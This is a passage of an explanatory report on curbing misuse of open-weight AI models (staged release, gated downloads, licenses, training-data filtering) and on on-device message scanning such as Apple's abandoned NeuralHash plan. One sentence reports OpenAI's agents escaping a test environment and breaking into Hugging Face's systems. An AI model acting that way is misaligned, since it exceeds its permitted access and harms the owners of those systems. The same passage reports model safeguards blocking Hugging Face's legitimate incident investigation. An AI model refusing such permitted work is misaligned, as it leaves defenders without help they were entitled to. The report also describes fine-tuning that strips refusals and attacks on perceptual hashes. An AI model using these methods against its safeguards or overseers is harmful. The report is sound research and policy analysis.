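People disagree about whether this made the world more dangerous. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." OpenAI competes with Z.AI, so it had a commercial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The same article cites a more reassuring test of another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. American and British government evaluators found that it failed to run code of its choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average with their safeguards off. But Kimi K3 scored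 only 32.2 on ExploitBench in Z.AI's tests, so its failure is fairly weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

### Releasing a model in stages

In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, proposed a longer series of steps in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A small group would first use the model on the company's servers, and the public would then get monitored access. The proposal also includes hosted fine-tuning, in which customers adapt the model while the weights stay with the provider. Customers could do more harm this way than with ordinary access, but the provider could still monitor them and cut them off. Vetted safety researchers could also examine the weights directly before the public gets them. The company would move to the next stage only when the evidence supported it, and might never release the weights to the public.

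The company had just released the weights of its model, Inkling. Before the release, it ran internal tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. This last test matters most for open weights, because anyone with the weights can remove safeguards that depend on the model refusing. Even without its refusals, Inkling gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add material risk.

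That is a sensible way to judge one model, but each release raises the baseline risk against which companies judge the next. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, all of them can pass, even though the twentieth is far more dangerous than the first. Tse and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Inkling was also an easy case because it wasn't among the most capable models. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should stop a release.

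Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. Developers could release green-zone models with ordinary documentation and yellow-zone models in stages or only to approved users, but they would have to reduce the risk of a red-zone model before releasing it. They would judge a model by what a well-resourced group could turn it into, so an open-weight model would count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model's weights.

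### Asking for a name at the download

A developer can also publish weights but require people to request access. Hugging Face, the website where most open-weight models are available, lets developers do this with "gated" repositories. A demonstration page on the site, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, shows how this works by copying Z.AI's application form for security partners. Visitors must log in and review the conditions, and then a person reviews the request before granting access.

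Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that the weights of some future models might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, much like restricted medical databases. The comparison is limited because a hospital can often let researchers analyze records on its own computers without giving them a copy. If a developer does the same with a model, it is offering a hosted service, and users lose most of what they want from open weights, including the ability to work in private.

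Checking people's identity before they download a model will stop some who act on impulse or don't want to leave their name, but not anyone who can find a leaked copy. It still gives the developer a list of the people who downloaded the model, so the developer can write to them if someone later discovers a serious flaw.

### License terms

Licenses rely on the law instead of controlling who can get the file. Z.AI released earlier GLM models under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, but wrote its own license for GLM-5.3. Brand and Lambert (2026) quote its main restriction in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. A company must pass a security review before making any commercial use of GLM-5.3 if it or its affiliates sell access to AI models and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.AI decides what the review covers, within reason.

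According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Li Zixuan of Z.AI described a narrower rule, under which a company that large needs the review only if it wants to offer GLM-5.3 itself to customers. The text that Brand and Lambert quote also seems to cover a big cloud company that uses the model only internally. They point out that the license doesn't define "affiliates" either, which makes it harder for a cautious company to tell whether the rule applies to it.

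This rule covers the largest cloud companies, which could serve the model to huge numbers of customers who can't run it themselves. A review might lead these companies to screen those customers' requests. The rule doesn't apply to smaller hosting companies or to criminals who run the model themselves, because they don't have $10 billion in revenue. Developers are also moving in different directions on licensing. Kimi K3's license requires a commercial agreement from companies that host or fine-tune the model for others, while Google and Meta have switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Some of these terms probably have more to do with protecting revenue than with safety.

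People constantly adapt open models and republish the results, so a restriction on use also has to carry over to the adapted versions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and worked out which models came from which others. They then identified 1,916 original models whose licenses restricted harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware, and traced 133,812 descendants within ten steps, where a step might be further training, compression, or merging one model with another. To recognize restrictions, they used software that scored the wording of each license. In a sample of 200 licenses, 96 percent of those the software flagged contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91 percent of all those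 that did.

The restrictions disappeared from public view quickly. The share of descendants that still showed one fell by half every 1.31 steps. As a formula, the share after h steps is roughly

0.5^(h / 1.31)

which gives 59 percent after one step, 20 percent after three and about 2 percent after seven.

Some of these descendants openly declared a permissive license, but many declared nothing usable. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how often the public record was good enough to tell whether a restriction applied. The record was good enough for 38 percent of models one step from the original. That share was somewhat higher over the next few steps, then fell to 26 percent at the sixth step and 9 percent at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share first drops below 20 percent there, a threshold they chose. A 10 percent threshold would also put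 the horizon at the seventh step, and a 30 percent threshold would put it at the sixth.

WhatsApp copies a message's forward count along with the message, but nothing copies a license into a new set of weights, so the person who publishes an adapted model has to state the terms again, and many don't. Xu and colleagues compared this with PyPI, the main library of software for the Python programming language, where packages list the other packages they need in a form that software can read. License restrictions weakened from one package to the next there too, from 1 on their scale to 0.42 after two steps, but then roughly leveled off. The comparison is loose because it measures how strict the licenses were, not whether anyone could find them.

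They also simulated some remedies. A rule that each model inherits its ancestors' terms had no effect on the horizon when the website enforced it for fewer than half of the models with missing information. This rule is limited because many of these models have no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. Requiring every publisher to declare a license worked better. Enforcing that rule for 75 percent of the models moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, although individual runs ranged from eight to more than 30.

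None of this shows whether people obeyed the licenses. A restriction can still be legally binding after it disappears from a model's page, and criminals will ignore it even when it is clearly displayed. Its disappearance matters more to honest deployers, such as a clinic that might download a fourth-generation derivative with no way of knowing that the original developer had ruled out medical use.

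### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since a developer can't control what people do with the weights, it can try to make the weights less useful for harm. The usual method is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. But the knowledge is still in the model, and people with the weights can undo the refusals. The alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training text before the model learns from it.

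O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same kind of text, with and without material relevant to biological weapons. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which let more than 90 percent of the documents through without further checks. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and decide which were a problem. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total.

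The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version that didn't list the choices, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

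The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models also did not regain the knowledge after training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly weakened one of the best earlier methods. This would protect a deployer who retrains a model for innocent reasons from restoring the knowledge by accident.

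The ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) estimates that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. The cost of computing therefore won't deter a serious attacker. Finding suitable text and having the skill to use it is probably the larger obstacle, but anyone who succeeds can publish the result for others to use without repeating the work.

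Filtering also can't stop a model from using a fact in a document that someone gives it, and many AI agents can search the web for documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that when dangerous information is that easy to find, the model probably adds little, because the person could have searched for it without help. That argument is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing if the hard part is understanding and combining a hundred technical papers.

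Later results have been mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works best when developers remove a whole technical field, and that it works poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language or for very narrow topics. One attempt on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective. It's hard to tell why results differ, because developers often don't publish how much they removed. Tse and colleagues still rate filtering among the most durable defenses, while Thinking Machines considers it an open research question. A more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed, and GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

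GLM-5.3 also shows why the method may not carry over to hacking. Z.AI built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. It became better at attacking software through practice, so removing documents from the base model's training text might have made little difference. Leaving out the practice would have made the model worse at finding and fixing flaws. Developers lose less by leaving out knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

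### The hardware barrier

A freely available model is useful only to someone who can run it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. It uses only 40 billion of them for any one piece of text, which saves a lot of computing. But it may need different ones for the next piece, so the machine normally keeps them all in memory. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware requirement brutal. An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 or 32 gigabytes.

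Tse and colleagues think this barrier concentrates the misuse of the largest models among well-resourced groups. It does make misuse harder, and nobody has to enforce it. But the barrier is weakening. People have already reduced the minimum to 217 gigabytes by storing the parameters less precisely, at an average of about 2.3 bits each instead of 16, which usually lowers the model's quality. Anyone can also rent a suitable machine by the hour or pay a hosting company to run the model.

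Prices are falling too. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on cyberattacks. One test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' list prices, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are not fully comparable, because the cheapest model didn't get as far as the others. On shorter tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost 28 cents, a 45-fold difference. Between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the price fell only from $15.17 to $6.12.

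These are prices for using a model on someone else's servers. A criminal who wants privacy has to buy or rent the hardware and may pay considerably more, especially if it sits idle much of the time. Still, it is clear enough that prices are falling. Unlike WhatsApp, which can tighten its forwarding limit whenever it likes, a developer that relies on the size of its model for protection cannot stop that protection from weakening.

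### Who the limits hold back

All of these limits also affect people with good reasons to use the models. Identity checks, for example, end anonymous use. A journalist in an authoritarian country may want an open-weight model because no company will see the journalist's questions. An identity check at download wouldn't reveal the questions, but unlike WhatsApp's forwarding limit, it would put the journalist's name on a list that a government could demand.

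These limits also burden some users more than others. Tse and colleagues say open weights help people adapt models to less common languages and run them without a reliable internet connection. A university in a poor country may want to do both, but it is less able than a state-backed hacking group to wait weeks for approval or buy a rack of expensive chips. The limits would also hinder safety research. Thinking Machines notes that researchers discovered how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study open weights directly.

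Some critics argue that restrictions don't improve safety. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access alone moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern, and it favors controls built into the chips instead. An industry letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, accepts that developers lose control of released weights but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The letter is dated July 24, 2026, and 235 companies signed it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). NVIDIA sells the chips on which people run these models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

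One incident supports the letter's argument. OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to use an AI model to investigate, but the safeguards on the American models it tried treated the work as hacking and blocked it, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. If only approved partners could use such models, approval would have to be fast enough for a company in the middle of an emergency.

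In return, the limits give defenders time. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. During this gap, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. Z.AI's two-week delay added only about a tenth to the four-month estimate. The delay may have helped more than that suggests, because security partners could work with the model that was about to become public. Defenders who weren't partners had no access to it during those two weeks.

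The value of delaying a release also depends on the danger. A short delay makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, because it gives people time to fix software flaws before attackers can use them. But nobody can make people less vulnerable to a biological weapon by changing human biology in two weeks, or in seven months. For a model that could help someone make such a weapon, the developer needs either to leave the knowledge out or to withhold the weights.

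Vetting also lets a company leave out its critics when it chooses security partners, which it can't do with a public download. Z.AI gave up that power after two weeks, at least over the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept it, because organizations must register with them to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help prevent companies from excluding critics. A government institute could also decide who gets access, but that wouldn't help a researcher whose own government distrusts her.

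## Scanning messages on the user's device

WhatsApp's forwarding limit can't single out a forged photograph, because doing so requires software that examines the content. In an encrypted chat, that is only possible on the phones at either end. An on-device check examines a message on the user's phone before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it. The message is still encrypted in transit, so the service carrying it can't read it. How private the conversation remains depends on what happens when the check finds something.

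### Warning, blocking and reporting

An on-device check can warn the user, block an action, or report the user to someone else. People often call all three "scanning", which makes it hard to tell which one they are arguing about.

Scam detection is a fairly uncontroversial example of a check that only warns the user. Since 2025, Google's Messages app has been able to check texts from unknown numbers for signs of a scam, such as a friendly stranger who gradually turns the conversation to investments. The analysis runs on the phone. If it finds a likely scam, the app warns the user, and Google receives details of the conversation only if the user reports it.

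Other checks block an action without telling anyone. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique of on-device scanning by 14 security researchers, mentions photocopiers that refuse to copy banknotes. A messaging app could similarly refuse to send any picture on a list of banned images. This would keep the attempt private, but a mistaken block would go uncorrected unless the user complained. A government that controlled the list could use it to censor people without spying on them.

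A reporting check notifies the service, the police or a parent of a match. "Client-side scanning" usually refers to this design, although Abelson and colleagues also use the term for the other designs.

In August 2021, Apple announced a warning system and a reporting system on the same day, which Abelson and colleagues think may have confused the public. The warning system, Communication Safety, was an optional feature for children's accounts. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), software on the child's phone would look for sexually explicit pictures in the Messages app, blur any that arrived, and warn the child before they viewed or sent one. Apple would learn nothing about the messages or what the child did.

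But parents of a child under 13 could also choose to receive a notice if the child went ahead after two warnings. In a security review of both systems, Apple (2021) said the notice would not include the picture. For these families, the feature would still have been a system for reporting to parents. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* relayed advocates' fears that the feature could reveal a gay or transgender child's identity to hostile parents. Apple left the notices out when it released the feature in December 2021.

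AI developers face the same choice between warning, blocking and reporting when they use a guard model, a classifier that screens a model's prompts and outputs.

### Apple's plan for iCloud photographs

Apple's reporting system would have looked for known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo library. It covered only pictures on their way to that library, not messages or pictures that stayed on the phone. Most companies that look for such images do so on their own servers, where they can examine every picture. Apple wanted to make the comparison on the phone so that it would learn nothing about a user's other pictures. According to Apple, it would have worked like this:

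1. Child safety organizations, which hold the known images, send Apple their perceptual hashes. Apple keeps only hashes that came from at least two organizations under different governments. It then encrypts the list so that nobody can read it on a phone, and ships the same list to every user as part of the operating system.
2. Before a picture goes to iCloud Photos, the phone computes its hash with a program called NeuralHash. A cropped, resized or black-and-white copy should get the same hash as the original.
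3. The phone compares this hash with the encrypted list using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that hides the result from the phone. It puts the hidden result and a low-resolution copy of the picture into an encrypted "safety voucher", and uploads the voucher with the picture.
4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching pictures only after the account passes a threshold, initially set at 30 matches. They can never open the others.
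5. Apple's servers compare the low-resolution copies with the known images again, using a second hash function that Apple keeps secret. An employee then looks at them. If they show child abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The user can appeal.

The threshold in the fourth step doesn't depend on Apple's good behavior, because Apple lacks the key until there are enough matches. Each matching voucher contains one share of the key. In a standard method for splitting a key with a threshold of two, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on that line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line. For a threshold of 30, the method uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

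Apple also didn't want its servers to count matches below the threshold, since even a count of three might make someone look suspicious. So the phone would occasionally replace a real voucher with a dummy that the servers couldn't tell apart from a match.

### What a threshold does to false alarms

A made-up example shows why Apple needed the threshold. Suppose one picture in a million is illegal, and a detector flags 90 percent of illegal pictures and one in 10,000 harmless ones. Among a billion pictures, 1,000 are illegal. The detector flags 900 of these and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags are correct.

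Now suppose that the system flags accounts instead of single pictures. A million people have 10,000 pictures each, and 100 of those people have 100 illegal pictures each, so one picture in a million is still illegal. An innocent person's library produces one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it produces at least k is roughly

1 − e^(−1) × (1/0! + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(k − 1)!)

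| Matches needed to flag an account | Innocent accounts flagged | Guilty accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 632,000 | 100 | 0.02% |
| 5 | about 3,700 | 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1 on average | 100 | 99.9% |

The detector is the same in every row, but it looks useless with a threshold of one match and excellent with a threshold of ten. This is because innocent people rarely collect many false matches, while these offenders collect about 90 real ones.

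Apple's detector was much better than the one in the example. When Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the American clearinghouse's list, it got three false matches, and it got none from about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be safe, Apple assumed a false match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured. It then chose the threshold of 30 to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. The arithmetic supports this, because at the assumed rate a person would need more than five million photographs before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

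That calculation also treats errors as independent, which makes the figure of one in a trillion less certain than it looks. People often take bursts of nearly identical photographs, and NeuralHash is supposed to give nearly identical pictures the same hash. One false match could therefore lead to a dozen more, unless the system counted those pictures only once. The human reviewer would presumably have noticed 30 pictures of the same scene.

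The figure also covers only accidental matches. Researchers have altered pictures so that their perceptual hashes no longer match, and have made harmless pictures whose hashes do. A threshold offers little protection against a deliberate attack, because someone who can produce one false match can probably produce 30. Apple was relying on the secret second hash and the reviewers to catch such attacks.

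A high threshold also limits what the system can find. It would not alert Apple to a person with 20 known images, or to someone who sent a child a single one. The system would also not recognize images of new abuse. The threshold suits a photo library, where offenders may keep large collections, better than a chat, where one message can do harm.

### Why Apple abandoned the plan

Apple postponed the system after researchers published attacks on NeuralHash, and dropped it in December 2022. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," Apple said in a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*. The company said it would expand Communication Safety instead. At the same time, it introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos, which prevents Apple from scanning the pictures of people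 who turn it on.

Apple gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, after Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, asked why it had backed down. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that the company had concluded it couldn't build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users", according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023). He thought scanning could give attackers new ways in and implicate innocent people. He also thought it might create demand to search other encrypted messaging systems, AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection* reports.

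Apple had mostly come to agree with its critics about what other people might do with the system once it existed, and the error rate played little part in its reasons. Gardner's group still thought the original design had made Apple a leader in privacy. Apple's conclusion deserves more weight than an outsider's because it had designed the system, had a strong incentive to defend it in 2021, and had spent another two years talking to child safety groups and security experts. Its change of mind doesn't prove that nobody could build a safe version, especially since Apple sells phones partly on privacy and so had commercial reasons to avoid the dispute.

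### Recognizing fact-checked pictures

The same matching technique can warn users about false content without reporting them. In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020), Reis, Melo and colleagues found that people in public WhatsApp groups in Brazil and India kept sharing false pictures after fact-checkers had debunked them. They proposed that WhatsApp store hashes of the debunked pictures on each phone. The app would compare the hash of each picture sent or received with this list and label any match as false. WhatsApp would not need to see the picture. Users could submit many of the pictures for fact-checking through tiplines.

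The list would take up little space. A common type of perceptual hash is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so the hashes of 100,000 debunked pictures would total about three megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph.

By a later estimate, such a system could catch up to 40 percent of the shares of potential misinformation in public groups. The figure matches Kazemi and colleagues' data on the 2019 Indian election and has the same limits, because it assumes instant verdicts and includes pictures that nobody had checked. It also assumes that every phone gets each new hash at once.

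On-device labels would still reach people who never write to a tipline, such as a cousin who believed the picture and was about to forward it. A label could stop the cousin from forwarding it, even if it didn't change the cousin's general views.

If phones report nothing, the system is harder to oversee, because WhatsApp can't tell how often the labels appear, how often they are wrong, or whether people forward the pictures anyway. It could ask for volunteers or collect totals in a form that hides individual answers, but under full secrecy the company learns about mistakes only when users complain.

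### What the critics object to

Abelson and colleagues oppose client-side scanning in general and say their analysis holds no matter whom the system notifies. The four claims they rely on are considerably stronger against systems that report people than against systems that only warn them.

Abelson and colleagues first argue that outsiders can't audit a hidden list of hashes. Possessing images of child abuse is illegal in many countries, so independent researchers can't inspect the pictures behind the hashes, and a hash doesn't show what its picture contains. Someone could add the hash of a protest photograph without users noticing. Apple tried to address this by requiring each hash to come from two organizations under different governments, but Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list.

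Apple also planned to publish a fingerprint of the whole list, so that users could confirm they had the same one as everyone else, and to let auditors check that it contained only what the organizations had supplied. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022), two senior technical officials from British intelligence, go further and say that child protection groups could keep one consistent list, with cryptographic proof of its contents and private audits. They expect the legal and policy problems to be harder than the technical ones. They are probably right that the system could prove that nobody had altered the list since the auditors approved it, but the public would still have to trust whoever looked at the pictures.

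Human review is another safeguard. Apple argued, in a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, that a planted hash would have no effect unless its reviewers also knew which innocent pictures to report and someone forced them to. This argument is strong if an infiltrator at a child safety organization planted the hash, but weaker if a government that can give orders to Apple's local staff did.

The objection is much weaker when the phone only warns the user. Fact-checkers publish the pictures they debunk, so anyone could check a list of those pictures. A nudity classifier has no list, and nobody can tell from its code exactly what it will react to, but users see every warning and can judge whether it makes sense. In Apple's reporting system, by contrast, the phone could not determine whether a picture had matched, and the user could not find out either.

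Second, Abelson and colleagues claim that governments would widen the scope of the scanning. They point to Green Dam, software that China required on new computers from 2009. The government promoted it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Abelson and colleagues also note that Apple had given in to governments before. In 2021, for example, it removed an app made by supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Apple could have extended its scanner from pictures to text with a software update.

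Apple replied that it would ship one list worldwide and never update it separately, so that a government couldn't quietly target its own citizens. This would have made a change easier to notice, but Apple wrote the software and could still have altered that rule under pressure.

A system that warns the user could be expanded to report to others, because the classifier that recognizes nudity is already on the phone and a programmer could connect it to a reporting channel. Abelson and colleagues are therefore right that the capability is worrying no matter who is notified first. But the same argument would apply to the face recognition software already on phones and to the antivirus programs that examine every file on many computers. Abelson and colleagues accept antivirus software and ad blockers on the grounds that they protect the user. A scam warning seems to belong with these if the user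 can turn it off, but a warning that the law requires and the user can't turn off is much closer to what they fear.

Their third claim is that scanning makes every phone a target. Attackers can take the software apart on their own devices, look for bugs and test attacks on it, which they can't easily do with a scanner on a company's server. Many older Android phones no longer get security updates, so a flaw might stay open for years. Green Dam had a bug that let any website a person visited take over the computer. The attacker might also be someone close to the user, such as a violent partner, who could misuse a system that reports intimate pictures.

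Any new software on the phone carries some of this risk, including software that only warns. But an attacker has less to gain from a warning system. If someone sends a woman a picture designed to trigger a false match, a reporting system may put her under investigation, while a warning system only shows her a pointless warning. Apple considered the case of an abuser who pressures an adult into using an account set up for a young child. The phone would have warned her before she opened or sent a flagged picture that going ahead would notify someone, and it would have sent no notice if she stopped. This would have helped her avoid the notice, but it would not have made the relationship safer.

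Finally, Abelson and colleagues argue that scanning treats everyone as a suspect. Police normally need a warrant to tap a phone, and the average wiretap in the United States cost $119,000 in 2020, so investigators have to choose their targets. Once a scanner is on every phone, searching one more person costs almost nothing. Supporters can reply that Apple's cryptography would have hidden everything about people with no matches. That is meaningfully different from an officer reading their messages, but the phone would still have searched their pictures for the authorities without any reason to suspect them.

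This last objection hardly applies to a scam warning, because nobody suspects the person who receives it. People might still feel uneasy about software that examines every message, but they should feel less uneasy if nothing leaves the phone and they believe that.

### What supporters hope to achieve

The best argument for reporting systems is that people who trade abuse images don't report each other, so complaints can't replace these systems. According to anoni.net's *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps a list of known abuse images, says that matching against such lists works, is already in use and protects privacy. Eurochild, a network of children's organizations, wants companies to have permanent legal permission to look for every form of online child sexual abuse, including grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust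 to abuse them.

Levy and Robinson report that in 2021 the US clearinghouse received 29.4 million reports and sent 102,842 reports to the UK's National Crime Agency, which passed 20,038 of these to local police. In Britain that year, more than 6,500 people were arrested or went to the police voluntarily over offenses related to child abuse, and authorities protected more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson say they can't show which arrests resulted from which reports. The numbers come mostly from scanning on companies' servers, so they indicate what might be lost through encryption rather than what scanning on phones would achieve.

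They think much of the public debate focuses too narrowly on offenders who send each other known images. They distinguish this from several other situations, such as teenagers who willingly exchange nude pictures, adults who pass on an abuse video out of disgust, and offenders who groom children. These distinctions help show where a warning might be enough.

For grooming, Levy and Robinson suggest that a language model on the child's phone could look for risky conversations, warn the child, and encourage the child to report them to human moderators. The child decides whether anyone else sees the conversation. Because the check runs on the child's phone, an offender can't switch it off as he could on his own, and the child has little reason to install a modified app. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that a false warning could damage an innocent relationship, and they want more research on this.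 The children most in need of help may also ignore the warning, because grooming works by making them trust the adult.

A warning also seems suitable for people who forward an abuse video in outrage. Levy and Robinson believe that such people account for many of the clearinghouse's reports. Telling them that each copy harms the child again, and that sending it may be a crime, might stop some of them without a police investigation. A warning could also lead teenagers who exchange pictures willingly to reconsider, while an automatic police report could seriously harm them.

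Warnings are useless against two offenders who trade images, since both already know what they are doing. The case for reporting is strongest for these offenders, but they can also evade it most easily. Levy and Robinson expect them to use modified apps that withhold or falsify reports, but say there are ways to make this harder.

Reporting would still catch careless offenders. Companies have scanned their servers for years, and people continue to upload known images to services that openly look for them. A scanner on phones would probably find some of the same people, at least until they switched to another app. Whether that justifies a scanner on everyone else's phone depends on how many offenders it would find and how well a country's courts could limit the scanner to its original purpose. Nobody has good evidence on how many it would find, because no large messaging service has tried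 it.

Levy and Robinson are less worried about false matches than the critics, because several people check a report before the police act. This review protects a flagged person from wrongful arrest, but not from having strangers look at private pictures. It also requires many reviewers. Abelson and colleagues calculate that with billions of messages a day, an error rate of one in a thousand would send millions of messages to moderators. A threshold like Apple's can prevent this when offenders have large collections, but not when the system has to act on a single message.

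### The law in December 2026

Neither the EU nor the UK currently requires companies to scan encrypted messages on people's phones, but British law could be used to order it.

A temporary EU regulation adopted in July 2026 allows companies to scan messages voluntarily until April 3, 2028, but expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control". The original proposal covered encrypted messages, but negotiators for the Commission, the Parliament and the member states have provisionally agreed to leave them out. This would presumably rule out client-side scanning too, although the agreement could change before the text is final.

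The remaining dispute is about unencrypted messages. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes it as a choice between letting companies scan everyone's messages and requiring them to scan those of suspects. The Parliament wants searches limited to known images and particular users, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for new images and grooming too, according to a German diplomatic cable summarized by anoni.net. One of their arguments is that Spanish campaigners found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

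Negotiators had hoped to finish on December 8, 2026. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still open on December 2. Breyer (2026), a longtime campaigner against the law, reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had just signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. If the talks fail, the temporary rules will continue to apply until 2028.

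In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom published new child safety rules on November 16, 2026. They require large platforms to look for abuse images, including new ones, but only in content that users share publicly. Campaigners had asked for scanning on phones, but Ofcom replied that the Online Safety Act gives it no power to regulate devices (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

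Section 121 of the same Act, by contrast, lets Ofcom order a company to use approved software to find child abuse images, even in private messages. The software must meet the government's accuracy standards, which came into force only in September 2026. Ofcom has not announced that any product has met them. An order to an encrypted service would almost certainly revive the argument over client-side scanning, because the service can't search the messages on its servers.

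Ofcom also dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for finding child abuse images. Its rules therefore let companies decide whether to offer scam warnings.

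## Safety checks that run beside a model the provider cannot watch

A company can run a chatbot's safety filter next to the model, inside an enclave that its own staff can't look into. The filter can still stop a dangerous answer, much as a phone can warn its owner about a message without notifying anyone else. But the company doesn't find out when the filter works or when it fails.

Meta's Incognito Chat is the main example, because it brings the secrecy of WhatsApp messages to a chatbot. Before it existed, questions to Meta AI in WhatsApp reached Meta's servers in readable form, as law professors Christakis and Swire point out in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). Meta promised in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (May 13, 2026) that nobody, including Meta, could read Incognito Chat conversations.

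Incognito Chat handles only text and is for WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app. In mid-August, Meta still said on its launch page that the feature would reach users "over the coming months", according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), so some people may not have it yet. In July, WhatsApp began testing a companion feature, Side Chat, as Sobotka (2026) reported in *WhatsApp pracuje na funkci, díky které si s MetaAI popovídáme o konkrétním*. Side Chat lets users privately ask Meta AI about an existing conversation.

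### From the phone to the enclave and back

Incognito Chat runs on a system called Private Processing, which Meta built in 2025 to summarize WhatsApp messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains what happens to a request:

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential from Meta. The credential shows that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app, but not which user sent it. It works only a limited number of times, so Meta can still stop one account from flooding the system.
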